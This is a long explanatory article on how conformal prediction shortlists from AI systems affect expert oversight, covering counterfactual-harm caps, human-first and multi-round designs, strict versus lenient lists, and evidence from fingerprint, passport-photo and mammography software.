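For each possible cut-off, the developers count the calibration cases in which the expert was right but the list would omit the correct answer. If there are k such cases out of n, the cut-off is acceptable when (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no greater than the cap. With 1,000 cases, the lists may block up to 19 of the expert's correct answers under a 2% cap and up to nine under a 1% cap. With the clinic's 120 photographs, a 1% cap would allow none, and with fewer than 99 photographs the rule could not certify any restriction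 at that level. As with coverage, the guarantee holds on average over new patients and calibration sets.

This approach improves on a coverage target because the cap accounts for what the doctor knows. If she regularly recognises lymphoma from what patients say on the call, her unaided diagnoses in the calibration set will be right in cases where the software gives lymphoma a low score, and the method will lengthen the lists. A clinic that caps harm at 2% can also leave out more than 2% of right answers, as long as the doctor would have missed most of them on her own.

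This measure counts only the correct answers an expert would have given without the list, so the measured harm of any list is zero for an expert who knows nothing. If doctors who rely on shortlists gradually lose the ability to recognise rare conditions, the measured harm would fall and a new calibration would permit shorter lists. To recalibrate, the clinic would also need to withhold the list in some cases, because doctors restricted to a shortlist don't provide new unaided diagnoses.

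Under the weaker assumption, the developers must keep the whole upper bound below the cap. As lists grow longer, the first part of the bound falls and the second part rises, so the method divides the cap between the two parts and accepts only list lengths between a minimum and a maximum. In the running example, no list could meet a reasonable cap. The expert alone is wrong in 2,400 cases and the AI's top answer is wrong in 1,500, so in at least 900 cases she is wrong and the top answer is right. Every list includes the top answer, so the upper bound is always at least 9%. A hospital that wants a 1% cap would therefore have to rely on the stronger assumption, which it cannot test.

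### What the data showed

Straitouri and colleagues applied the method to 32,431 unaided judgements by 145 people, who had sorted noisy photographs of everyday things, such as bears, clocks and ovens, into 16 categories. The researchers left out the highest of the four noise levels, because people did poorly at it, and built shortlists with five classifiers. On the noisiest images they kept, people were right 77.1% of the time, while the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 69.1% to 84.6%. They used a tenth of the images for calibration and the rest for testing, and repeated this with 50 random splits.

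Any restriction caused some harm with every classifier. Lists with higher coverage were longer and caused less harm. On the noisiest images, the most accurate lists caused more harm than a 1% cap allows, so there was a trade-off between accuracy and harm. This trade-off was minimal on the two easier noise levels, where people alone were right in 90% and 86% of cases.

The conflict at 1% may be narrow. The method was often stricter than it needed to be, because small calibration sets make the estimate of harm uncertain. In an appendix, the researchers report that with larger calibration sets, the method more often allowed lists whose harm was close to 1%, and that these lists happened to be the most accurate.

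The 145 people had never used a list, so the researchers used a statistical model of how people choose among options to predict how accurate they would be with one. The researchers then repeated the analysis on 194,407 judgements by 2,751 people who had to choose from lists in the experiment described in the next section. Their accuracy differed somewhat from the model's predictions but followed the same trend. Restricting people's choices again caused harm, and there was again a trade-off between improving accuracy and avoiding harm. The estimate of harm still assumes that anyone who would answer correctly without a list would also do so with a list that includes the right answer.

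The earlier illustration of three coverage levels shows how a cap could increase total errors. In it, 90% coverage led to 1,270 errors and 95% coverage to 1,450. If the doctor knows 40% of the answers missing from the list at both levels, the list blocks 400 of her correct answers at 90% coverage and 200 at 95%. Under a 2% cap, the clinic would have to choose 95%. Then 200 fewer patients would be misdiagnosed in cases the doctor alone would have got right, but 180 more would be misdiagnosed overall.

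The paper acknowledges several limits. The method assumes a fixed population and calibration data that records both the right answers and the experts' answers without error. It treats all wrong answers as equally bad, so mistaking eczema for psoriasis counts as much as missing a lymphoma. An average cap can hide large differences between demographic groups. All the evidence comes from one collection of noisy photographs, so the results may not generalise to medicine. The people and the classifiers both worked from the image alone, so the experiments also leave out the kind of expert knowledge that critics care about most, such as what a patient says on the call.

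### Is it the right thing to count?

Sawant and Stensrud argue against ever using counterfactual harm to guide decisions, because it can't be measured directly and can rank options inconsistently. In their invented example, patients with latent tuberculosis can receive strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics or no treatment. The outcomes are ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

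| Treatment | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | One sixth die (1), five sixths keep latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | Half develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (2), half are cured with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | Five sixths develop tuberculosis resistant to several drugs (3), one sixth are cured without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Strong antibiotics help at least half of the patients compared with no treatment, so they help at least as many as they harm. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. A doctor who always switches to the treatment that helps at least as many patients as it harms could therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which compare worst with no treatment.

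This problem does not affect shortlists as long as every answer is simply right or wrong. In that case, a system helps more people than it harms exactly when it is more accurate than the alternative, and any number of systems can be ranked consistently by accuracy. Inconsistency becomes possible when outcomes have several grades, as they would if designers followed the suggestion of Straitouri and colleagues to weigh errors by their consequences. A cap that always compares the system with the unaided expert would avoid some of this inconsistency because its reference point is fixed.

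Sawant and Stensrud instead favour comparing average outcomes, weighting each by how good or bad it is. By that standard the strict shortlist in the running example does no harm, since experts give 8,550 right answers with it and 7,600 without. Comparing averages is a reasonable way for a hospital to choose between systems, because nobody knows in advance which patients will be among the 200. It is less useful for judging oversight, because the average does not show how often an overseer had the right answer but could not enter it, which is what critics of strict shortlists want to know.

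A doctor can write down her diagnosis before she sees the AI's shortlist. If the correct diagnosis later becomes known, the clinic can check whether she had written it down and the shortlist left it out. An antibiotic cannot be tested this way on a single patient, because the patient cannot both take it and not take it.

### Letting the human go first

Sima Noorani, Shayan Kiyani and two co-authors built a system on this order of events in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*. The human first proposes a set of plausible answers. The AI then removes some and adds others, subject to two conditions:

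- If the human's set contains the right answer, the chance that the final set omits it must be no more than ε.
- If the human's set does not contain the right answer, the chance that the final set includes it must be at least 1 − δ.

The designers choose ε and δ. The first condition limits what the paper calls counterfactual harm, though the term has a different meaning here. It concerns only whether the AI deletes a right answer that the human had listed, not what she finally chooses. The second condition requires the AI to correct some of the human's oversights.

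The shortest sets that meet both conditions provably follow a rule with two limits on the misfit, one for answers that the human proposed and another for the rest. Suppose the doctor proposes psoriasis and lymphoma, and the limits are 0.97 for her proposals and 0.85 for other conditions. Eczema, with a misfit of 0.50, is added to the list. Psoriasis, at 0.75, stays. Ringworm's misfit of 0.88 is too high for it to be added, though it would have stayed if she had proposed it. Lymphoma, at 0.96, was missing from the doctor's original shortlist but now stays because she proposed it.

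Developers set the limits by dividing past cases into those where the human's set contained the right answer and those where it did not, then calibrating the limits separately for each group. An online version adjusts the limits during use. After each case, it changes only one limit, depending on whether the human had proposed the right answer. Over time, this keeps both error rates near their targets even if people change how they propose answers, for example because they have learned where the AI is strong.

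In one test on the noisiest photographs, people proposed two labels for each photograph, and the right label was among them 80% of the time. The targets were to keep 95% of the right answers that people had proposed and to recover 70% of those they had missed. The final sets contained the right answer in 90% of cases and averaged 1.49 labels, while sets from an AI working alone averaged 1.65 labels and contained the right answer about as often. In a test on synthetic patient records, a single proposed diagnosis was right 71% of the time. Adding GPT-5 produced sets that contained the right diagnosis in 91% of cases and averaged 1.59 diagnoses. With the older and weaker GPT-4o, the sets contained it in 90% of cases but averaged 2.84 diagnoses.

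The researchers formed the image sets by pooling labels from several people and took the diagnoses from a rule-based system, so no individual expert proposed any of these sets. The tests show that the method can combine two sources of information into short lists with high coverage, but they do not measure how often a doctor would think of the right diagnosis or what she would do with the final list.

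Scaled up to 10,000 cases, the image test has 8,000 in which the human proposes the right answer, and its target allows the AI to delete that answer in 400 of them. That is 4% of all cases, twice the harm in the running example, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the human here proposes two answers instead of one. Asking the human first lets designers limit this harm directly, but they have to set a low limit to make it rare.

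### Conversations over several rounds

A doctor may also think of lymphoma only after seeing the AI's response. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (*Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, 2026) therefore let the human and the AI exchange sets and messages until the human decides to stop. The AI's set in each round depends on what the human has proposed so far.

In a longer exchange, having had the right answer could mean that the human has it in her current set, kept it for two rounds in a row, or mentioned it once and dropped it. The framework lets users write their own rule and then restricts how often the AI omits the right answer when the rule applies. After each case, the software raises or lowers its two limits. After T cases, the error rate exceeds the target by at most (1 + η)/(ηT), where η is the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.05 and 1,000 cases, that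 is 2.1 percentage points. The proof makes no assumptions about the people, the problems or the AI.

This design was tested on 50 people, who each completed 20 trials. In each trial, they estimated how many triangles, squares or stars a cluttered image contained. They saw the image for one second, gave a range of three whole numbers, and then saw the set of an AI that had worked from a degraded copy of the image. They then saw the image again for half a second, revised their range, saw the AI's updated set and gave a final range. They could ignore the AI throughout.

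In one version of the system, people whose initial range included the right number abandoned it in 5.1% of trials when the AI's set included it and in 35.3% when the AI left it out. In another version, people whose initial range missed the right number found it in 35.8% of trials when the AI supplied it and in 6.4% when it did not. The AI may have left out the right number mainly on difficult images, where people were also less sure, so the omission may not explain the whole difference. But Noorani and colleagues also randomly assigned people to versions with different harm limits, and people abandoned right answers more often under the looser limit.

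Omitting an answer did harm even though nobody had to follow the AI, so letting people choose answers outside the shortlist would not remove all the harm. But nearly two thirds of the people whose right answer the AI had left out kept it anyway, and a strict shortlist would have prevented all of them from doing so. Counting shapes after a one-second glance is very different from medical diagnosis, though, and a doctor with a good reason to suspect lymphoma might be more likely to stick with that diagnosis.

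One trial gives some idea of what happens when professionals form an opinion before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 physicians work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Average scores were 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the physician did, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The trial could not establish a difference between the two orders. In both, physicians were free to give any final answer.

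The physicians who went first answered each case before seeing the AI's opinion, so the researchers could compare their answers before and after. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, about 8% of the total. This comes close to directly observing gains and losses in the same person, though a second look at a case could change an answer even without an AI.

In human-first designs, the AI may also repeat what the human proposed, which makes its agreement weak evidence that the human is right. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent opinion included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where she had gone first, and in only 3% of those where she had not. In the shape-counting study, the AI also updated its estimates after seeing the human's guesses. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI score every condition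 before it receives the physician's proposal.

### The truth has to arrive later

All these methods need the right answer at some point. The capped shortlist needs it for every calibration case, and the online versions of the human-first designs need it after every case. The researchers in the shape-counting study knew the right answers because they had generated the images.

Partial feedback is a greater problem for a human-first system with two limits than for ordinary coverage. For ordinary coverage, the algorithms of Ge and colleagues and Yang and colleagues can work with only a report that the right answer was missing. In the human-first system, if the final list omits the right answer and nobody finds out what it was, there is no way to determine whether the software deleted the doctor's correct proposal or failed to add an answer she had overlooked, so it is unclear which limit to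 change.

The record of proposals makes it easier to find correct answers that the AI deleted. A clinic cannot order a biopsy for every rash, but it could follow up the patients for whom the AI deleted one of the doctor's suggestions, since they include everyone whose correct diagnosis was deleted. An ordinary strict shortlist leaves no such record.

### How far this answers the objection

Human-first proposals help more with noticing an error than with the other two steps in catching it, because every doctor has to form her own judgement before she reads the AI's list. Developers can also learn from the saved proposal, and anyone who later asks who made a mistake can see whether the doctor suggested the right diagnosis and the software removed it.

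Ensuring that the doctor can enter the right answer is harder. If the final list is strict, the doctor still cannot choose a diagnosis the AI has deleted, and the AI deletes the proposals it scores lowest. The designs limit how often this happens, but neither paper tested a version in which people had to choose from the final list.

A hospital could set ε to zero, so that the AI could add answers but never delete the doctor's. Any diagnosis she thought of in time would then remain available, and the objection would apply only to ones she thought of after the last round. But her wrong proposals would remain available too. In the running example, the expert alone is wrong in 2,100 of the cases where the right answer is listed, and the shortlist more than halves that number, partly by removing her wrong answer. If she can always keep her first answer, good results again depend on her knowing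 when to give it up, and strict shortlists were meant to avoid that dependence.

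## Experiments that restrict people to the AI's options

Designers of strict shortlists, which require people to choose one of the AI's options, doubt that people can tell when to choose something else. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested this by comparing strict lists with lenient ones, which allow other answers. People answered more accurately with the strict lists. This is the main experimental evidence for the restriction, although it is less clear why the strict lists did better.

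### Strict lists against lenient lists

The researchers recruited 2,751 participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each made about 70 judgements, sorting noisy photographs into 16 categories. People without help were right in 76.0% of cases, and the classifier was right in 84.8%.

Ranking 16 categories produces 16 possible lists for each photograph, from the top answer alone to the full set. The researchers collected judgements on every list for 1,200 photographs, 19,200 lists in all. They could then calculate people's accuracy at any coverage level from the judgements on the lists for that level. They used 120 photographs for calibration and the other 1,080 for the comparison.

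People did better with strict lists in all competitive settings. At very low coverage the two versions become similar, because many lists are empty and both versions then let people choose from all 16 categories.

Lenient lists helped people too. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) reused the lenient data in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, taking the lists built for 95% coverage. On a test set of 241 photographs, people with these lists were right about 85% of the time, compared with about 77% for people without lists. People with the lists were about as accurate as the classifier alone.

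Giacchetta and colleagues describe the lenient data as containing one judgement for each photograph at each list length, so the lenient result at any one coverage level rests on about 1,080 judgements, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Results at neighbouring coverage levels also share most of their judgements, since most photographs keep the same list when coverage changes slightly. A lead at many coverage levels is therefore weaker evidence than a lead in many separate experiments would be.

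In later trials with the same kind of list, again at 95% coverage, Giacchetta and colleagues found that about 65% of the lists they analysed contained a single label. A strict version of those lists would leave people no choice in these cases. The classifier was better at this task than the average participant, so some of the strict lists' advantage may come from taking decisions away from people rather than from helping them choose.

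### Why the lenient lists did worse

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez offer an explanation in an appendix. With a lenient list, people can gain by finding a right answer that the list omits. These successes were consistently fewer than the judgements in which the list contained the right answer and the person still got it wrong.

This comparison doesn't establish that people did worse because they left the list. The failures include people who left a list that contained the right answer, but also people who stayed on such a list and picked the wrong item, which they could have done with a strict list too. Suppose the doctor in the running example gets a lenient list and leaves it only when the right answer is missing and she knows what it is. She gets 200 more cases right than she would with a strict list. She also picks the wrong item in 950 cases where the right one is listed, so her failures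 outnumber her successes, as in the experiment, even though leaving the list only helped her.

The lenient list's advantage disappears if it leads her to abandon the right answer in 200 (2.3%) of the 8,550 cases she gets right with the strict list. If she abandons it more often than that, she does worse than a doctor who cannot overrule the list.

The later trials give a rough idea of how often people leave a list that contains the right answer. Giacchetta and colleagues analysed 1,827 trials in which participants were free to ignore the list. Participants chose an answer outside the list in roughly 8% of trials, but the right answer was missing from it in only 86 trials, or 4.7%. Even if participants had left the list in all 86, about four in ten of their outside answers would have come when the list contained the right answer. The real share is probably higher. But some of these participants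 would have picked the wrong item from the list anyway, so leaving it did not always lose them a correct answer.

Wrong departures may therefore explain much of the strict lists' lead. There could be other causes, such as people comparing the listed items less carefully when they have an "Other" option. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez have published their data, so someone could count the departures and find out how much of the lead they explain.

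### When leaving the list pays

Leaving a list improves accuracy when the best answer off the list is more likely to be right than the best answer on it. Three quantities determine this. Let m be the chance that the right answer is missing, given everything the doctor knows about the patient. Let f be the chance that she finds the right answer if it is missing, and k the chance that she picks it if it is listed. She should leave the list when

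m × f > (1 − m) × k

If the list has 95% coverage and the overseer has no particular reason to doubt it, the chance that the right answer is missing (m) is 5%. Even if she were certain to find any missing answer, looking outside the list would improve her accuracy only if she chose correctly less than about 5% of the time when the right answer was on the list. She therefore needs a specific reason to distrust this list before she looks elsewhere.

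Suppose the patient says that the patch has not changed for years, which in the earlier example raises m to about one third. The doctor thinks that if the list is wrong, the patient probably has lymphoma, so f is 80%. If she is good at telling the listed conditions apart and k is 90%, diagnosing lymphoma gives her a 27% chance of being right and choosing from the list gives her a 60% chance, so she should still choose from the list.

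Now suppose that eczema, psoriasis and ringworm look equally plausible to her, so that k is only one third. Choosing from the list gives her a 22% chance of being right. Entering lymphoma still gives her 27%, so she should do that, but a strict list would prevent it.

The rule treats all errors as equally bad, but a doctor would consider some worse than others. In the case where staying on the list is more accurate, she should still enter lymphoma if correctly diagnosing lymphoma is worth more than 2.25 times as much as correctly diagnosing a listed condition.

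### People who could leave but stayed

To use the rule, people need some sense of when a list is defective, and an earlier experiment suggests that they often lack it. In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) studied lenient lists before anyone had compared them with strict ones. They had 60 people label 15 photographs from a collection with 100 categories. One group saw a list with every photograph, and for three photographs the researchers deliberately listed only wrong answers. For one of these, a photograph of a forest, participants read that the classifier was 90% sure the answer was willow tree, snake, ray, crocodile or lizard.

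On these three photographs, 93.3% of the answers were wrong labels from the list, so at most 6.7% were right. The other group saw the same photographs without a list and, judging from the paper's averages, got roughly 28% right. So even when people were allowed to answer outside the list, they were right far less often than people who had no list.

Three photographs are a very small sample, and the text gave participants a poor estimate of m, implying that one list in ten would be wrong when the researchers had made three in fifteen wrong. Believing the text would have given participants good reason to choose from the list. In the shape-counting study, by contrast, nearly two thirds of people kept a right answer that the AI had left out. They had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may be why they were harder to mislead, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

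Babbar and colleagues also found that lists can raise trust without raising accuracy. In a smaller experiment, 30 people saw either the classifier's single best answer or a list that always contained the right answer. Both groups were right 76% of the time, but average trust in the model was 8.0 out of 10 with lists and 5.9 with single answers. An overseer who trusts the list more is presumably less likely to look for what it omits.

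### Deciding when to show a list

In the 15-photograph experiment, the group that saw no list for the three misleading photographs used a system designed to withhold some lists. Babbar and colleagues add an output to the classifier that means "leave this one to the human" and train it to use that output where the human is likely to do better. Participants then see a message that the classifier is unsure instead of a list. They were right 76% of the time with this system and 67% with ordinary lists. The researchers had picked photographs on which the ordinary lists failed unusually often, so the gain in normal use would probably be smaller.

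Giacchetta and colleagues develop a more general version called selective disclosure. For each case, they estimate how likely people are to make a mistake with and without the AI's help. The value of showing the help is how much it reduces that likelihood, and it is negative if the help makes mistakes more likely. If the system may help in at most 30% of cases, the best policy is to help where the value is highest and never where it is negative. As with counterfactual harm, nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the method relies on comparing different people.

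With the noisy photographs, people were right about 86% of the time when the system showed lists in up to 90% of cases, and 85% when it showed them every time. The method made a bigger difference in a second task, spotting fraudulent emails, where the AI suggested a single label. People were right about 79% of the time without suggestions, 76% when they always saw them, and 81% when the system could show them in at most 30% of cases.

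These figures come from existing answers. The researchers also ran new experiments with 545 people, each of whom classified 20 photographs or 20 emails. Some participants decided when to ask for help, while the software decided for others. Accuracy on photographs was 80% when the software decided and 77% when participants did, but there was no significant difference on emails. Participants who could ask for up to 14 lists of likely labels asked for only six on average, though the rules gave them a small incentive to ask for fewer.

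The photograph experiment also has some bearing on whether people notice errors. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. When the software showed no list, they rated their right answers 3.0 points higher than their wrong ones, compared with 2.1 points when it showed a list. People evidently had some sense of when they were wrong, but it was weaker with a list, perhaps because the software showed lists for harder photographs.

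A clinic could combine selective disclosure with strict lists by restricting the doctor to the list only when the software predicts that a list will help her. Giacchetta and colleagues did not try this because they wanted people to remain free to disregard the AI. This might prevent many out-of-list errors on the kinds of image that a classifier often gets wrong. But it would not help with the patient whose remark pointed to lymphoma, since the software's only input is the photograph.

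### A series of restricted choices

Straitouri and colleagues used the wildfire game to test strict lists when people make many decisions in a row. They had 1,600 people play ten games each. At every turn, an AI that had learned the game scored each burning tile. The software rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, added slight random variation, and let the player choose any tile within a certain margin of the top score. A margin of 1 allowed any burning tile, while a margin of 0 left the player almost no choice but the tile the AI scored highest.

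At the best margin, people restricted to the AI's preferred tiles scored 29.65% better than people who could choose any burning tile. The score depends on how many tiles catch fire, so this means roughly 30% fewer tiles caught fire. The restricted players also scored 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. This second result is more informative about oversight because they could beat the AI only by choosing tiles it ranked lower, so they must have corrected some of its decisions.

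The 2.31% may be a slight overestimate because the researchers tried dozens of margins and reported the best. Some of the result also follows from the design, because the designers can choose a margin that gives the player full control or almost none. The best margin should therefore do at least as well on average as either the person or the AI alone.

No version of the game highlighted the AI's top-scoring tiles while leaving the others available, so the experiment can't show whether players would have done even better that way. The lists also had no coverage guarantee. The margin applied to the AI's scores, and the researchers had no correct tile for each turn to check the lists against, so they could not count out-of-list errors. Players also got a new list each turn, which gave them another chance to reach a fire that had been off limits, whereas a doctor making a single diagnosis gets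 only one list.

### Equal coverage and unequal results

Calibrating separately for each group evens out coverage, but Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues found in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2025) that it can make people's decisions less equal.

Six hundred people each made 50 judgements in one of three tasks: identifying a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, identifying it from a short biography, or recognising the emotion in a voice recording. Some participants had no list. Others had lists designed to include the correct answer 90% of the time, either on average or within each age or gender group. These lists were lenient, because participants could choose answers outside them.

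In the photograph task, ordinary lists raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% for photographs of younger people but by only 8% for photographs of older people. With separate calibration, the odds rose by 37% for younger people and fell by 9% for older people. The estimates for older people are uncertain, so the lists may not have lowered the odds for them. But separate calibration widened the gap between groups in all three tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall pattern.

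List length appears to be the cause. The software has to add more items to reach 90% coverage in a group that is harder to classify. In the photograph task, calibrating the groups separately increased the largest gap in average list length between groups from 0.75 items to 3.16. Longer lists help people less, so the harder groups benefited least. Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for equal list lengths instead.

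That advice may not suit strict lists. In the earlier example, coverage was 68% for 1,000 patients with rare conditions, so the doctor cannot enter the right diagnosis for 320 of them. Even if she picks correctly from 97% of the lists that contain the right diagnosis, she diagnoses only about 660 patients correctly. If separate calibration raises coverage to 95%, the longer lists could be much harder to use, but she will do better as long as she picks correctly from more than about 70% of those that contain the right diagnosis. Equal list lengths might leave the gap in coverage as it was, and with a strict list, the doctor could not make up for it by entering a diagnosis that the list left out.

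### From paid volunteers to doctors

The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers doing tasks that need no professional training, and their mistakes had little consequence for them. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with specialists such as doctors, but warn that these would be expensive. Their own study cost £7,150 without specialists. Doctors might be better than volunteers at recognising a defective list because they know more about the subject, or they might choose options outside good lists more often because they are more confident.

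The researchers also measured how often people were right, which is only part of catching an error. In the strict condition, someone who saw a bear in the photograph but not on the list had to pick something else, and the researchers recorded that answer as an ordinary mistake. The data therefore do not show how many people noticed that the correct answer was missing. Participants had no button for reporting a faulty list, and nobody studied whether such reports would have led to better lists.

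Hospitals often seek second opinions in doubtful cases, but these can also fail to catch an error when experts are restricted to the AI's list. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) describes a system in which several experts each choose from the list and typically decide by majority vote. Adding experts may improve the choice among the listed answers, but they still can't choose an answer that the list omits.

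*Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for reading chest X-rays. An X-ray can show several abnormalities at once, so the AI checks for 14 findings and lists every one it considers likely enough. A second AI model writes arguments for and against each listed finding. The doctor accepts or rejects the listed findings but cannot review any that the AI has marked as absent.

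The designers had to decide how many real findings the lists could omit. In the calibration data, a cautious setting would have missed about 9% of the findings in an average image but listed 11.6 of the 14 possibilities. They chose a setting that listed 7.3, because small changes in the target made less difference there. With that setting, the lists missed about 43% of the findings in an average image.

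Banerjee and colleagues' figures for each finding imply that, in a test on 500 X-rays, the lists omitted 487 of 1,392 correct labels. Of these, 228 were for support devices, 37 were for "no finding", and the other 222 were for abnormalities, such as an enlarged heart. A doctor using the system could not have added any of the omitted labels.

The published results come from two AI models playing the doctor. Using the written arguments, they rejected many false findings, and the share of accepted findings that were real rose from 25% to 44% with one model and 41% with the other. But this design lets an overseer only reject findings, not add diseases the AI missed, so the share of real findings detected could not rise above the 65% on the lists. It fell to 59% with one model and 61% with the other. The lists had included eight of the nine collapsed lungs in the test set, and both simulated doctors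 rejected all eight.

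## Studies of people who are free to reject a machine's suggestions

A strict shortlist takes away an expert's freedom to overrule the machine. Critics overestimate that loss if she would rarely have used this freedom, or would have used it badly. Fingerprint bureaus, passport offices and breast-screening clinics have long used software whose suggestions professionals may reject, and researchers have measured what these professionals do when the suggestions are wrong.

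### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

When a fingerprint examiner uploads a mark from a crime scene, the software ranks the most similar prints in a database, and the examiner usually compares the top 10 to 20 by eye. Gibb and Riemen (2023) explain in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* that the right print may be missing from the list, most obviously because the police never took that person's prints. The examiner can reject every candidate, mark up the print's features differently and search again, so the list is not strict. A skin clinic could copy this by letting the doctor ask for the next ten conditions, which would probably include lymphoma.

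In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) tested how 23 working examiners use computer-selected lists of possible fingerprint matches. They put 3,680 lists of 15 prints each into the examiners' normal casework, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. Some lists contained the matching print, which the researchers placed in one of four positions, from first to last.

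The matching print's position on the list affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or wrongly called the comparison inconclusive. When they identified the wrong print, it was more likely to be one near the top, sometimes even though the right print was further down. In a report on the same research, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) add that position mattered most when examiners spent little time on a comparison. The software's similarity scores made no difference.

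These examiners were free to reject the print at the top, so freedom alone did not prevent the errors. When the right print was further down, a strict list would not have prevented the errors either. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) report in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that some examiners want to shuffle the candidates instead. A clinic could shuffle a conformal shortlist without losing coverage.

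A list that doesn't contain the right answer is a harder test, and mistakes there can be serious. The FBI arrested an innocent lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, after its examiners picked his fingerprint from a candidate list. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) studied such lists for face recognition in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. Australian passport officers check whether an applicant already holds a passport under another name. Software searches the passport database for faces similar to the applicant's, and the officer decides whether any of them is the applicant.

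The researchers tested 24 officers who do this as one of many duties, seven specialists in comparing faces, and 48 untrained students and members of the public. Each person saw 180 applicants, each with a list of eight candidates that commercial software had chosen from more than a million passport photographs. They had 18 seconds to study each list. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant, and for the rest the right response was that nobody matched.

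| Group | Correct decisions on all lists |
|---|---|
| Students and public (48) | 47.6% |
| Ordinary passport staff (24) | 48.1% |
| Specialist examiners (7) | 69.1% |

White and colleagues say error rates were similar whether or not the applicant was on the list, so the ordinary staff must have picked a stranger from about half of the lists with no match, although they could reject a whole list as easily as choose from it. Officers seem to do better with a single comparison. In an earlier study by White and Kemp (2014), they wrongly accepted 14% of "fraudulent" photographs when they compared each one with a live person.

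The software makes the task harder by picking the strangers who look most like the applicant, and a larger database contains closer lookalikes. Similarly, when a diagnostic shortlist leaves out lymphoma, the doctor sees the conditions that most resemble it in a photograph, so nothing on the list looks out of place.

When the list contained no match, the specialists picked a stranger about 25 percentage points less often than the others did. They were no better at avoiding the opposite error of saying that nobody matched when the applicant was on the list. Their skill seems to lie in telling similar faces apart, which an overseer must do to notice that the right answer is missing. Accuracy ranged from 20% to 85% among individuals and was unrelated to how long passport staff had been in the job. The study included only seven specialists, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, and White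 and colleagues could not determine whether it came from training, feedback or natural ability.

Untrained people can do even worse. Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 people recruited online a surveillance image of a robber and three similar-looking men whom facial recognition software had supposedly identified as possible matches. None of the three was the robber. Participants could answer "none of them", but only 24.8% did so, and 110 accused one of the men. The figure is rough because the study used a single case and most participants failed an attention check at the end. Still, the result suggests that a "none of them" option achieves little by itself if people assume the software has found the right answer.

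### How often the right answer is missing

Despite these results, a strict list would make no sense in a passport office. By one estimate that White and colleagues cite, about one application in 400 is fraudulent. For the other 399, every face on the list belongs to a stranger, and a strict list would force the officer to accuse one of them each time. Even an officer who wrongly accused someone in half of these cases would get about 200 of them right, while an officer using a strict list would get none right.

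The skin clinic's lists, by contrast, contain the right answer 95% of the time. Suppose the doctor rejects half of the lists that lack the right answer and only one in twenty of those that contain it. In 10,000 cases, she would reject 250 lists correctly and 475 wrongly. The same ability to spot a defective list is therefore much less useful when defective lists are rare.

People may also be worse at spotting defective lists when such lists are rare. White and colleagues cite laboratory studies of identity checks in which people were worse at detecting mismatches when only 10% of cases were mismatches. In their own experiment, half of the lists had no match. A doctor whose lists are defective one time in twenty might well be less watchful than their results suggest.

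### Cancers that the software did not mark

Breast-screening software of the early 2000s marked suspicious areas on a mammogram rather than listing diagnoses. It made about two marks per patient, and most were false alarms. Readers decided whether to recall the patient for further tests, and could do so even if the software had marked nothing. For a reader, an unmarked cancer is much like a diagnosis missing from a lenient shortlist.

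A British trial with 50 professionals found that this software made no significant difference to how many cancers they recalled. But the software missed only about 16 cancers in the trial, too few to study its failures. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Thirty of the cases had cancer, and the software had failed on 20 of those. Twenty readers from the trial examined the cases with the software's marks, and 19 other readers examined the cases without them.

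| Cancers | Recalled with software | Recalled without software |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on film, judging by the opinions of six experienced readers. Excluding those cancers, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

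The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers with the software also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, though that difference could be due to chance. General reluctance does not easily explain why the gap was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers but only 9 for correctly marked ones. The group with the software included more radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19), which should, if anything, have helped it.

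Alberdi and colleagues suggest that missing marks could mislead a reader in two ways. She may search an unmarked film less carefully and never see the cancer. Or she may notice something ambiguous but decide it is harmless because the software didn't mark it.

It was understandable that these readers trusted the absence of a mark. They knew the software from the trial, where it had missed about 30% of cancers, and nobody told them that it would miss two thirds this time. Only ten readers returned a questionnaire about the new cases, and four of them thought that the share of missed cancers had not changed. An overseer who bases her trust on the software's usual performance will trust it too much when that performance drops.

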